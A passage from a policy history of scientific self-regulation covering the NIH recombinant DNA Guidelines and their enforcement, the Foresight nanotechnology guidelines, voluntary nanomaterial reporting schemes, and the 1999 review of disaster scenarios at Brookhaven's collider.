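National politics followed a similar course but produced no law. In March 1977 the National Academy of Sciences held a public forum in Washington, where activists led by Jeremy Rifkin chanted "we will not be cloned". A coalition backed by environmentalists and some eminent scientists argued that the Guidelines would not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a separate federal commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted to extend the NIH's standards to industry.

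All the bills failed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and Yi describes Stanley Cohen as heavily involved. Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override local ones such as Cambridge's. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September 1977, after scientists presented new evidence that the risks were smaller than people had feared. Companies therefore remained free to ignore the Guidelines, except in a few places with their own ordinances.

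### The race to clone insulin

Insulin gave researchers the first strong commercial reason to ignore the rules. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral fellow in Howard Goodman's laboratory, was trying to clone the rat insulin gene. Ullrich used a plasmid called pBR322, believing that the NIH had approved it, but it still needed certification. According to Yi, the experiments ran from 16 January to 3 March 1977. The scientists learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the forbidden clones for about four more weeks, long enough to show that one contained insulin sequences.

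The laboratory eventually destroyed the clones. It then published its success in *Science*, describing work with a different plasmid that the NIH had certified. But the group had finished that experiment only three weeks after the certification, and some people suspected it had not done the work as described. The university investigated only after rumours spread. A writer who observed Herbert Boyer's laboratory at UCSF during this period reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

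The breach probably endangered nobody. The NIH certified pBR322 a few months later, and it became one of the most widely used plasmids in biology. But the episode is discouraging as a test of the rule, because the scientists continued after they knew about the breach, and the system for finding violations was little more than gossip.

Genentech, which Boyer had founded in April 1976 with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson, responded to the same rules differently. Its early insulin work took place in the UCSF laboratory. Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory at the highest level of containment (P4). Boyer did not want to work in one and had seen violations derail other people's projects. So in February 1977 Genentech arranged for two chemists at the City of Hope hospital, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build an insulin gene from scratch. The strictest rules covered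 DNA taken from animals, because it might carry unknown viral genes, and did not apply to a synthetic gene of known sequence.

The company announced in December 1977 that bacteria had made a smaller human hormone, somatostatin, by this method. Insulin followed in September 1978, along with a contract from the drug company Eli Lilly. Riggs later said the DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan", and Yi argues that without Asilomar somebody else might have made insulin first.

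This is some of the best evidence that the rules changed what people did. A company with a lot of money at stake reorganised its research around them. The synthetic gene removed the danger that the rule addressed, even if using it could be called evasion.

Grace found that industry in general followed the Guidelines voluntarily. Companies had practical reasons to do so, because Congress was considering legislation and an accident could have brought lawsuits. Cohen also told a symposium in June 1976 that Stanford would require companies that licensed its patent on gene cloning to obey the NIH rules. Stanford had little chance to act on this, because the patent office did not issue the patent until December 1980, after the NIH had considerably relaxed the rules. Stanford's licensing manager had admitted in 1974 that the main safeguard against misuse was scientists' responsible conduct.

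### Why the NIH loosened the rules

The evidence that Asilomar had lacked began to arrive in June 1977, when about fifty specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Many worked on infectious disease, expertise that had been scarce at Asilomar. They discussed *E. coli* K-12, the strain that nearly all gene-cloning laboratories used. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had lost much of its ability to colonise the human gut. Volunteers who swallowed it stopped excreting it within days. To start an epidemic, a bacterium must survive stomach acid, attach itself to the gut, multiply, cause illness and spread to other people, and these abilities depend on many genes working together. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to the NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting pieces of foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

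The conclusion addressed only the risk of an epidemic. K-12 might still harm a laboratory worker or pass a plasmid to a hardier strain, and a few participants objected that Gorbach's summary had understated such possibilities. Susan Wright, the historian who studied the Asilomar tapes, later argued that scientists and officials had used the agreement about epidemics to settle a wider question.

NIH scientists led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the original fear more directly by, in effect, staging in mice the accident that critics of Janet Mertz's plan had feared in people. They put the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some preparations carrying two joined copies of the viral genes caused infections when injected, but far less efficiently than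 the virus itself. Critics emphasized that result, while most molecular biologists found the experiment reassuring.

Another argument came from biologists' discovery in 1977 that animal genes contain introns, stretches that a cell must cut out before it can use the gene's instructions. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a random fragment of animal DNA was even less likely to make a working protein in *E. coli* than people had assumed.

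By late 1978 the NIH was relaxing its rules on DNA from higher organisms. The relaxation continued over the next few years, and Grace judges that by 2015 the Guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. In 1982 the advisory committee rejected a proposal by David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and another biologist, Allan Campbell, to make the Guidelines voluntary. The proposal would have removed the compulsion that made the rules effective.

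Yi gives commerce more of the credit for the loosening, arguing that political campaigns for deregulation and for private ownership of discoveries contributed to it as they gathered strength from the mid-1970s. They probably did, since scientists who faced commercial competition had good reason to press for easier rules. But commercial pressure alone does not explain which rules survived. The NIH freed routine work with K-12, for which it had evidence, and kept control of experiments whose dangers were plainer. Researchers still need NIH approval to clone genes for the deadliest toxins. They also need it to give a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if that could make a disease harder to control. Scientists had first asked one another to defer such experiments in the letter of July 1974.

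### Enforcement in human trials

A more deliberate violation of the Guidelines came in 1980, when Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by putting new genes into patients' bone marrow cells. By the time the university's committee on human experiments refused permission, he had treated one patient in Jerusalem, and he treated another in Naples soon afterwards. He had told the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he used it anyway. Neither patient seems to have benefited or been harmed.

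After the press reported on Cline's experiments, the NIH investigated and found that he had broken its Guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. He lost grant money and resigned as head of a university division. For three years the NIH attached its findings to his grant applications and required special assurances about his research. Making compliance a condition of funding worked as intended in this case, even though the experiments had taken place abroad.

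The advisory committee took responsibility for reviewing human gene therapy in the 1980s, and the Guidelines required researchers to report serious adverse events in their trials to the NIH promptly. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a metabolic disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania after doctors infused him with a modified adenovirus. The NIH then asked other researchers who used such viruses for their records. They sent in reports of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported promptly.

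Many of the events probably resulted from the patients' existing illnesses, since a large share of gene therapy patients had advanced cancer. Researchers had often reported the events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates trials under its own law, but the FDA kept such reports confidential. About 94 per cent of the reports had not reached the NIH on time. The NIH had been able to punish Cline because a newspaper exposed him, but it had no similar way to learn that hundreds of reports were missing.

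In 2019 the NIH stopped requiring researchers to register gene therapy trials with it and cut the associated reporting, saying the existing regulatory system already captured the information. The FDA mainly runs that system, so the task passed from a body that scientists had asked for to a regulator with legal powers. That year the NIH also renamed the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and broadened its job to advising on emerging biotechnologies.

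### How well the local committees work

The institutional biosafety committees are now responsible for most oversight, and there is little evidence of how well they perform. ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed people in the field in 2025 and 2026. In its response to the NIH's plans for reform, it asked for the committees to have authority and funding comparable to those of committees that review human and animal research (ABSA International, 2026).

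Some of the attached comments are blunt. One commenter said that interpretations of laboratory safety differ wildly between institutions, and that the NIH should consider an institution's safety record when awarding grants. Nine other people endorsed that comment. Another commenter described researchers and managers negotiating over safety levels, and proposed that no institution be allowed to declare its own laboratory safe again after a serious breach. A third worried about administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals.

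These opinions include no accident rates or comparisons between committees, and they come from people whose own standing would rise if the NIH agreed. But the agency's director shares part of the concern. In *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*, Bhattacharya (2025) invited institutions to reassess whether their biosafety committees receive the same support as other committees. Outsiders can now check for themselves to some extent, because the NIH requires institutions to post the minutes of all biosafety committee meetings held since 1 June 2025.

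### The draft policy of August 2026

The NIH's proposed replacement for the Guidelines would keep the local committees and keep compliance as a condition of funding, but would change which experiments are covered. The current Guidelines do not cover a laboratory that grows ordinary tuberculosis bacteria, but they apply if it adds a gene that makes the bacteria glow, even though the gene probably makes them no more dangerous. Under the draft, both experiments would need approval from the full committee. The table shows the main changes, based on a comparison by NIH (2026). "Risk groups" rank microbes from 1 (those that do not cause disease in healthy adults) to 4 (the most dangerous).

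| | Guidelines in force | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Genetically modified organisms, unmodified human pathogens, toxins and prions, where human health may be at risk |
| Plants | Covered | Not covered |
| Institution's duty to the NIH | Register a committee and update the details yearly | Give a written assurance, which the NIH approves for up to four years |
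| Lower-risk experiments | No delegated review | One committee member or a small group may approve them |
| Requests for weaker containment | The NIH decides | The committee decides for risk group 2; the NIH decides first requests for groups 3 and 4 |
| Incident reports | Available under freedom of information law | Institution posts them online |

The NIH would also extend the condition to all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards at any institution that receives any NIH funding. Institutions would have to notify the agency of the most serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. They could also send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre. The NIH promises not to use those reports against them unless the incident infected someone or released something into the environment. This concession is sensible because people who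 expect punishment tend to keep quiet about small errors.

The draft would also move approval for cloning deadly toxin genes and transferring drug resistance from the NIH to local committees. Controls on these experiments go back to the 1974 letter. Work that needs the NIH's own approval would include new or poorly understood microbes and certain requests for weaker containment. A separate federal policy against dangerous gain-of-function research may still apply to some of the toxin and drug-resistance experiments.

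Before it wrote the draft, the NIH held six regional listening sessions and received more than two hundred comments, a much wider consultation than the scientists at Asilomar attempted. The public could comment on the draft until 19 October 2026. By early December the agency had not issued a final policy, and the Guidelines remained in force.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

Neither the old rules nor the draft deals properly with organisms intended for release. The draft covers only laboratories. NIH (2024) revised the Guidelines to cover gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows, but the revision again applied only to contained research. John Marken, a biologist, argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 outlook equated containment with safety, and that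 this no longer necessarily works for engineered crops or for microbes meant to clean up pollution.

Marken helped lead discussions on this problem at the Spirit of Asilomar, the meeting that marked the conference's fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. About 300 people from six continents attended, roughly twice as many as in 1975. A fifth of them were young researchers, and the organisers also invited social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous groups. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) describes debates on five themes, including biological weapons, artificial intelligence and mirror life.

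The meeting reached no common conclusion. Participants spent the following three months drafting statements called "entreaties", and the organisers published any that at least 10 per cent of attendees endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the total as 27. One condemns biological weapons, a subject that Baltimore had ruled out of order in 1975. Another proposes ways to assess the environmental risk of released organisms. Two deal with genetic engineering in conservation, and according to Cobb both only set out the arguments on each side.

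An entreaty needed only about thirty signatures to be published, so it may represent a small minority of those present. Cobb thinks the number of interests involved made a single vote impossible, and he sees the entreaties as starting points. The organisers of the 1975 meeting got agreement by asking one narrow question and setting a noon deadline. They also had a funder waiting to use the answer, whereas no funder had promised to adopt the entreaties.

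Cobb reports that, despite the wider attendance, participants hardly discussed gene drives, the genetic engineering of humans or gain-of-function research, the last of which the organisers had explicitly raised. The wider attendance also did not satisfy critics of self-regulation. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) publicised an open statement, issued during the meeting, that challenged the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals the meeting might produce.

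One example from the meeting illustrates that restraint achieves little when nobody can enforce it. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Rice University reports that within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the viral data back and posted the altered model online.

### Did the rules make anyone safer?

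Grace separates the immediate aims of the Asilomar scientists from their ultimate one. They achieved the immediate aims. Researchers widely followed the Guidelines, and the NIH relaxed them as evidence came in. The ultimate aim was to prevent harm from recombinant organisms, and the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Fifty years of safe research is therefore weak evidence of how well the rules would have protected anyone from a real danger.

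The Asilomar rules would probably have helped somewhat if the experiments had been dangerous. Grace points out that the disabled strains of *E. coli*, for which the organisers had high hopes, proved hardier than their designers believed, so that barrier would have been weaker than planned. Counting how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories after 1975 might show how well containment worked, but Grace did not attempt this. It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped the research if it had looked much more dangerous. They wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation, and many believed that nobody should restrict science.

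As a side effect, the new rules forced molecular biologists, many of whom had never learned to handle microbes, to adopt safer habits. This was the rules' clearest benefit, and Paul Berg and George Church, a Harvard geneticist, both regard it as one of Asilomar's most important results. The safer habits were valuable even though recombinant DNA was harmless, because many biologists also work with dangerous organisms. But Baltimore told Grace that worry about recombinant weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural ones, which he thought were still more effective.

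Scientists wrote the Asilomar rules, but a federal agency made them compulsory, a city council extended them to companies, and journalists helped to expose the violations at UCSF and in Los Angeles. Baskin and colleagues' description of the history as four decades of successful self-regulation therefore fits the drafting of the rules better than their enforcement. Hurlbut, who blames self-regulation for later public distrust, may also overstate how much the scientists governed themselves.

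Some form of control would probably have come without the conference. In Britain, a committee under Lord Ashby, a botanist, reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and recommended that the work continue under precautions. Britain later required laboratories by law to notify the authorities of such experiments. But the government's research advisers had appointed the committee in response to the letter that Berg and his colleagues published in July 1974. The letter may have mattered more than the conference, since it led governments to start working on the problem before the conference began.

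## Nanotechnology: the Foresight Guidelines and the voluntary reporting schemes

In February 1999, twelve people met for a weekend in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar, to write rules for machines that nobody knew how to build, whereas the Asilomar rules had covered experiments that laboratories could already do. A few years later, governments began to ask about a more ordinary danger, the extremely small particles in products that companies were selling. Scientists knew little about how those particles affected the people who made or used the products.

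### Two worries under one name

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a DNA molecule is about two nanometres wide. Most nanotechnologists work on materials with features smaller than 100 nanometres. In the 1980s, however, the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" for a more ambitious proposal to build products atom by atom, using programmable machines the size of bacteria. He later called this molecular manufacturing. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, compares such a machine to a computer-driven loom that handles single atoms instead of thread.

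One tiny machine would take far too long to make anything large, so in early designs, the machines would first copy themselves. If every machine made one copy of itself each hour, a single machine would become nearly 17 million in a day. If the machines could use plants and soil as raw material, they might keep copying themselves until the material ran out, an outcome nicknamed "grey goo".

Nanoparticles do not copy themselves, but they may be harmful because a finely divided material can behave differently from a solid lump of it. Cutting a one-centimetre cube into cubes ten nanometres across increases the total surface from six square centimetres to 600 square metres, and many chemical reactions take place at surfaces. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) records a March 2005 workshop where Richard Denison of the campaign group Environmental Defense said that aluminium,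 the metal in drink cans, can act as a catalyst in rocket fuel when the pieces are small enough, and that some nanomaterials might pass from the blood into the brain. At the same workshop, the chemist Vicki Colvin said that suppliers sold carbon-60, a ball-shaped molecule, with a safety sheet that called other forms of carbon "nuisance dust".

Grey goo seems to have worried the American public less than other risks of nanotechnology. Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication, told the workshop about a 2004 survey of 706 people, who worried most about losing their privacy and least about self-replicating robots.

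### The Monterey workshop

Drexler's supporters organised the first review. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded in 1986 to prepare society for his technology, held the Monterey workshop with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a foundation that researches it. The twelve participants included Drexler, Foresight's president Christine Peterson, Ralph Merkle, who had designed molecular factories on paper, and Reynolds, a law professor. The workshop was a self-review of only Drexler's branch of nanotechnology, which was mostly theory, so the participants had few colleagues whose experiments they could restrict.

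Foresight wanted rules this early so that researchers would understand the risks, and it hoped that organisations sponsoring research would adopt the rules. Reynolds also describes the Guidelines as a kind of inoculation against hasty lawmaking. He thought that Congress tended to learn of new technologies from alarming news stories and then act quickly and badly, and that it would do less damage if somebody had already thought the subject through. A similar fear of legislation influenced some scientists in 1975, although Congress was not yet threatening to regulate molecular manufacturing when the Guidelines were written.

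The group had agreed on a draft but was still debating whether it was ready for wide publication when *Wired* printed an article by Bill Joy, a prominent computer scientist, in April 2000. Joy warned that self-replicating technologies might endanger humanity and suggested giving up some research. Foresight invited him to discuss the draft in May. He proposed requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. Foresight published the first public version in June.

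### Rules for replicators

The Guidelines of 2000 were mainly about preventing replicators from escaping and multiplying. Their first development principle prohibited any artificial replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Others discouraged designs that could evolve and called for ways to trace replicating systems. The drafters also listed controls that engineers could build into the machines:

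| Control | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Artificial fuel or "vitamin" | The machine needs a substance that does not exist in nature, so it stops working if it escapes |
| Broadcast instructions | The machine depends on signals from a transmitter, which its operators can switch off |
| Encrypted blueprint | Any copying error scrambles the instructions, so a mutated machine cannot build anything |
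| Shared control paths | Parts of the machine cannot work on their own |
| Termination date | The machine stops after a set time |
| Audit trail | Each act of replication leaves a record that investigators can follow |

Several of these controls apply Asilomar's idea of biological containment to machines. Encrypting the blueprint is meant to improve on biology, because one wrong digit would make all of a machine's instructions unusable, whereas a bacterium often survives a mutation and occasionally does better than its parent. Reynolds adds that designers could limit how many generations a machine may produce. A limit of ten would stop the hourly copier in the earlier example at 1,024 machines.

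These controls would work much better against accidents than against malice, because a builder who wants a dangerous machine can leave them out. Reynolds considers abuse the real problem. The drafters tried to address it by restricting the means of molecular manufacturing, where possible, to people who had agreed to follow the Guidelines, and they wanted to give those who refused less access to patents, technology and markets. But they did not say who would decide which people were responsible enough, and they declined to endorse any treaty. They argued that a ban 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01 per cent.

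By April 2006 the Guidelines had reached version 6, which Neil Jacobstein, another of the original twelve, had substantially rewritten. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself. He says the responsible way to develop molecular manufacturing uses no such devices. This prohibition was stricter than the rule of 2000 but required less sacrifice, because nobody could build such a replicator and Drexler, its best-known theorist, no longer thought anyone needed one. In 2004 he and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, had argued that a factory could make products of any size with specialised tools that build larger tools, much as a car plant does.

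### Marking one's own work

Jacobstein recast the Guidelines as scorecards in 2004, borrowing the idea from quality programmes in industry. Version 6 has separate scorecards for professionals, companies and governments. Users rate their own compliance with each guideline from 0 (none) to 5 (high). Nobody checks the scores, and a low score has no consequences.

Self-scoring can help a company find its own weaknesses, but it is poor evidence that anyone has changed their behaviour, especially when the rule concerns equipment that nobody owns. Any chemist in 2006 could truthfully claim to comply fully with a ban on autonomous replicators. On Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, this part of the Guidelines scores close to zero.

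The drafters recognised that stronger methods might be needed later, such as laboratory certification, surprise inspections and heavy penalties. They hoped the text would eventually become specific enough to support a law. In 2006 Jacobstein still described these measures as steps for the future. He thought professional ethics and custom were at least as effective as law in preventing unsafe practices, though he accepted that laws were sometimes appropriate.

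He and the earlier drafters took the NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA as their precedent. Private companies had voluntarily submitted their plans for review under those guidelines, and the drafters concluded that advance preparation could work. The comparison leaves out that companies had a reason to comply because of the threat of legislation and the NIH's power over grants, a power Foresight lacked.

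When Foresight announced the Guidelines, Jim Von Ehr, the head of the early nanotechnology company Zyvex, said that the company "fully supports" them. In the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), he also proposed a funding condition, which the Guidelines lacked. He urged grant-making agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before they funded advanced work. Zyvex was not an independent supporter, however, since two of its senior scientists had helped to prepare the Guidelines.

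Jacobstein's history of the document, which runs to April 2006, lists reviewers, conferences and appearances before Congress, but names no funder that adopted the Guidelines. He concedes that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation of industry "made acceptance difficult". Foresight's 2000 version did not include that admission. A company that endorsed the Guidelines would have associated its products with runaway machines and invited regulation, while gaining nothing tangible.

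The Foresight Institute writes in *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* that it also joined an international effort in 2005 to define the field's terms. After three years the committee had not agreed on a definition of "nanotechnology".

### Did the Guidelines regulate the wrong thing?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who took molecular manufacturing seriously. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who had commented on drafts of the Guidelines, observed in 2006 that nearly half of the guidelines dealt with self-replication, even though they treated it as unnecessary and unlikely. Lewis (2009), who quotes this criticism, calls escaped replicators a red herring. He thinks rules about the replication machinery distract from the harder question of what the people or programs in charge of such systems will do with them.

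Jacobstein partly agreed. He wrote that the main risks of molecular manufacturing lay in its products, such as large quantities of cheap and powerful weapons. A factory that followed every rule about replication could still make those. A strict prohibition might even hinder defence. Lewis summarises the inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument that any system able to stop hostile replicators would have to replicate too. Rothblatt preferred to give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators.

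Lewis also thinks the comparison with Asilomar was mistaken, because molecular biologists in 1975 already had a working technique. In 2009 self-replicating machines were, in his view, still decades away, most scientists doubted the idea, and no useful experiment was on hold until guidelines were written.

Writing such rules early has some advantages. Engineers can add a safeguard to a design more easily before companies have invested in it, and nobody yet has a commercial reason to resist. Reynolds argued that protections built into the most basic parts of the technology would probably prevent accidents. But someone has to maintain early rules until the technology arrives, and the drafters had to guess which features would matter. Within five years of the first public version, work by Drexler and Phoenix had made the main danger the guidelines addressed look avoidable.

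The drafters were also too relaxed about the particles already in use. Jacobstein called it reasonable to assume that regulators would deal with them systematically by extending existing health and environmental regulations, but this took much longer than he seemed to expect.

### The academies' report of 2004

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology in June 2003, when public figures including Prince Charles were expressing concern about it. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), is only partly a self-review because the government commissioned it. The working group was also broader than the one in Monterey. The engineer Ann Dowling led it, and its members included nanotechnologists, the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt and Anthony Seaton, a specialist in occupational lung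 disease.

The group found no evidence in the scientific literature that the feared self-replicating machines were possible, so it concentrated on particles and made recommendations that inspectors and legislators could act on at once. It advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous until research showed otherwise, and to keep them out of waste. It also wanted regulators to treat the nanoparticle form of a chemical as a new substance, and manufacturers to list nanoparticles among the ingredients of consumer products.

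The government accepted that more research was needed but declined to pay for the dedicated research centre that the academies had proposed. The Royal Society continued to press its case. *RCEP* (2006), its advice to a royal commission, maintained that scientists had an important role in developing new technologies responsibly.

It then tried to influence companies directly. In 2006 it started work on a Responsible Nano Code with the investment firm Insight Investment and the Nanotechnology Industries Association. The code, completed in 2008, had seven principles, which covered board accountability, the involvement of interested groups, workers' safety, risks to the public and the environment, wider social effects, dealings with business partners, and openness. Unlike the Foresight Guidelines, it was meant for businesses that already had workers and products to protect. But it was voluntary,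 and its principles were so general that a company could interpret most of them to fit what it already did.

### Asking companies to volunteer

Regulators had a practical reason to begin with voluntary reporting, since they did not know which nanomaterials companies were making, in what quantities, or whether existing law covered them. Denison explained at the 2005 workshop that an American manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical, but not before it makes one already on the official list. If ordinary titanium dioxide is on the list, a company can make it in particles ten nanometres wide without notifying the agency, because the molecules are the same.

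Britain's reporting scheme came first. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) sent its proposal to more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies. Defra said it had very little evidence on the risks and wanted data from companies and government research before discussing which controls would be appropriate. In advice published by the Royal Society, the academies broadly supported the scheme, provided it did not delay research on health and the environment.

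The two-year scheme opened in September 2006. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* quotes the minister, Lord Rooker, as saying it was critical that as many organisations as possible take part. The chairman of the industry association welcomed the scheme as an important step towards appropriate controls.

Few organisations took part in Defra's Voluntary Reporting Scheme. The lawyer Bergeson (2007) reported in *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* that Defra had received nine submissions after the first year, seven from industry and two from universities. Defra's scientific advisers blamed the guidance documents and recommended improving them. In May 2008 the total was still nine, according to Bergeson (2008) in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, and Defra was paying for a telephone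 survey to learn more about the companies. By the seventh quarterly update, the total had reached eleven. Unclear paperwork may have discouraged some companies, but so small an increase suggests that it was not the main obstacle.

The United States put more effort into its voluntary scheme. The EPA opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, after two and a half years of meetings and consultations. Its staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. In the basic part, companies sent in information they already had. In the in-depth part, they agreed to help produce new test data.

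According to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), twenty-nine companies and associations had reported on 123 materials by 8 December 2008, and seven more had promised to report. But more than forty of the materials came from a single supplier of laboratory chemicals, Strem, including gold particles coated with sugar and others shaped like triangles. Many of the 123 materials existed only for research. Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happened to a material in the environment, which were among the information the EPA most needed. Only four companies had agreed to take part in the in-depth testing.

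The EPA also estimated how many nanomaterials companies had not reported. It took a commercial database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products that appeared to contain them, removed the entries outside its scope, and compared the rest with the submissions it had received by 1 September 2008, which covered 106 materials. Companies had apparently not reported about 90 per cent of the different nanomaterials likely to be on the market. The estimate is rough, because the database mixed research materials with commercial ones and included foreign suppliers. But the EPA also found large gaps when it compared the materials by chemical, ignoring differences in size and shape. It identified 91 existing chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form, and only 28 of them appeared in the submissions. For 13 of those 28, companies had reported only research uses.

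The EPA nevertheless called the programme successful so far. It had learned how companies handled nanomaterials, and it had found several firms that should already have notified it about their carbon nanotubes and carbon-60 under existing law. The second result matters more than the number of submissions suggests, because it brought some companies into an already compulsory system. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) emphasised the missing 90 per cent instead. The agency concluded, much as its critics did, that most companies were "not inclined" to test their products voluntarily.

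Companies had commercial reasons not to take part. Testing costs money, and a company that found a hazard would have given regulators a reason to restrict its product while competitors that had reported nothing kept selling theirs. Many participants also marked information as confidential, which limited what the EPA could publish.

### From requests to requirements

In November 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the British government, published its own study. It saw an "urgent need for more testing" (quoted in Bergeson 2008, *UK RCEP Releases Latest Report on Nanotechnology*). According to a news story archived by News Sniffer, the commission also wanted to make reporting compulsory. Experts it had consulted thought safety data might take up to two decades to catch up with new materials.

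France was the first large country to act on this idea. Since 2013 it has required companies that produce, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanoparticle substance in a year to declare how much they handled and what it is used for. Companies were still filing these declarations more than ten years later.

The European Union introduced its rules product by product. Since July 2013 cosmetics makers have had to print "nano" beside nanoscale ingredients on the label, much as the academies had proposed in 2004. From January 2020 companies registering chemicals under REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, also had to describe the nanoscale forms and provide safety information on them. That came close to what the academies had requested more than fifteen years earlier, that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances.

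The American rule is weaker. In its 2009 evaluation, the EPA said it would consider using its legal powers both to collect information and to order tests, but its general reporting rule, which took effect in August 2017, does not require new tests. Companies had to report once on each nanoscale material they made or processed, using information they already had or could reasonably obtain. The EPA could still demand tests of an individual new chemical, and it did so for some carbon nanotubes. For older chemicals in nanoscale form, companies could still largely choose whether to fill the gap in toxicity data that the voluntary programme had exposed.

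### What a real product and a regulator added

Both efforts drew little voluntary participation. Foresight had one prominent corporate supporter, and most nanomaterial companies ignored official requests for information. The regulator's legal powers did not persuade these companies to respond, perhaps because they doubted that it would use those powers soon.

When few volunteers came forward, the EPA could compare the submissions with products on sale and show how much was missing. Officials could then cite the shortfall as a reason for compulsory rules, which they had the legal authority to write. Foresight, by contrast, had no violations to count because no replicators existed, and nobody was responsible for taking over if the scorecards were left blank.

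Nanoparticles had both a visible hazard and a regulator, while replicators had neither, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The DNA rules lasted without proof of harm, but laboratories were already doing the experiments and a funder could punish violations. Molecular manufacturing had no such experiments to control, so even if a funder had adopted Foresight's pledge, little would have changed at first.

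The later rules also do not prove that the voluntary schemes were a useful first step, because France and the EU had their own reasons to regulate chemicals and might have acted at the same time without the British and American trials. The schemes may even have delayed regulation, a risk the academies had warned about in 2006. The EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary programme in June 2005, and its compulsory rule took effect twelve years later.

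## Particle colliders: reviews whose purpose was to reassure

Most companies ignored what the nanotechnology reviewers asked of them, but the physicists who reviewed the safety of particle colliders in 1999, 2003 and 2008 asked for no limits. Each time they concluded that a new machine could not destroy the Earth and that its operators could go ahead. Because these reviews were meant to reassure, whether researchers changed their behaviour matters less here than whether outsiders had good reason to believe the reviewers.

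### Brookhaven, 1999

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them in a published comment, but he also raised the possibility of a disaster involving "strangelets", which he called "not plausible". As Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*, the comment seems to have started the strangelet scare. In July the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

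Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to investigate: Wilczek himself, Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. They finished their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, on 28 September. It considered three dangers.

- **Black holes.** A tiny black hole might swallow the matter around it. The panel calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to make one.
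- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might be only temporarily stable, like water that has cooled below freezing without turning to ice. A violent collision might then start a change that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.
- **Strangelets.** Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and a small lump of it is a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet.

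A strangelet disaster would have required strange matter to be stable, very small lumps of it to survive at least briefly, a collision to be able to produce one, and that lump to be negatively charged. The panel thought each of these conditions unlikely and saw no reason to delay the collider.

### CERN, 2003 and 2008

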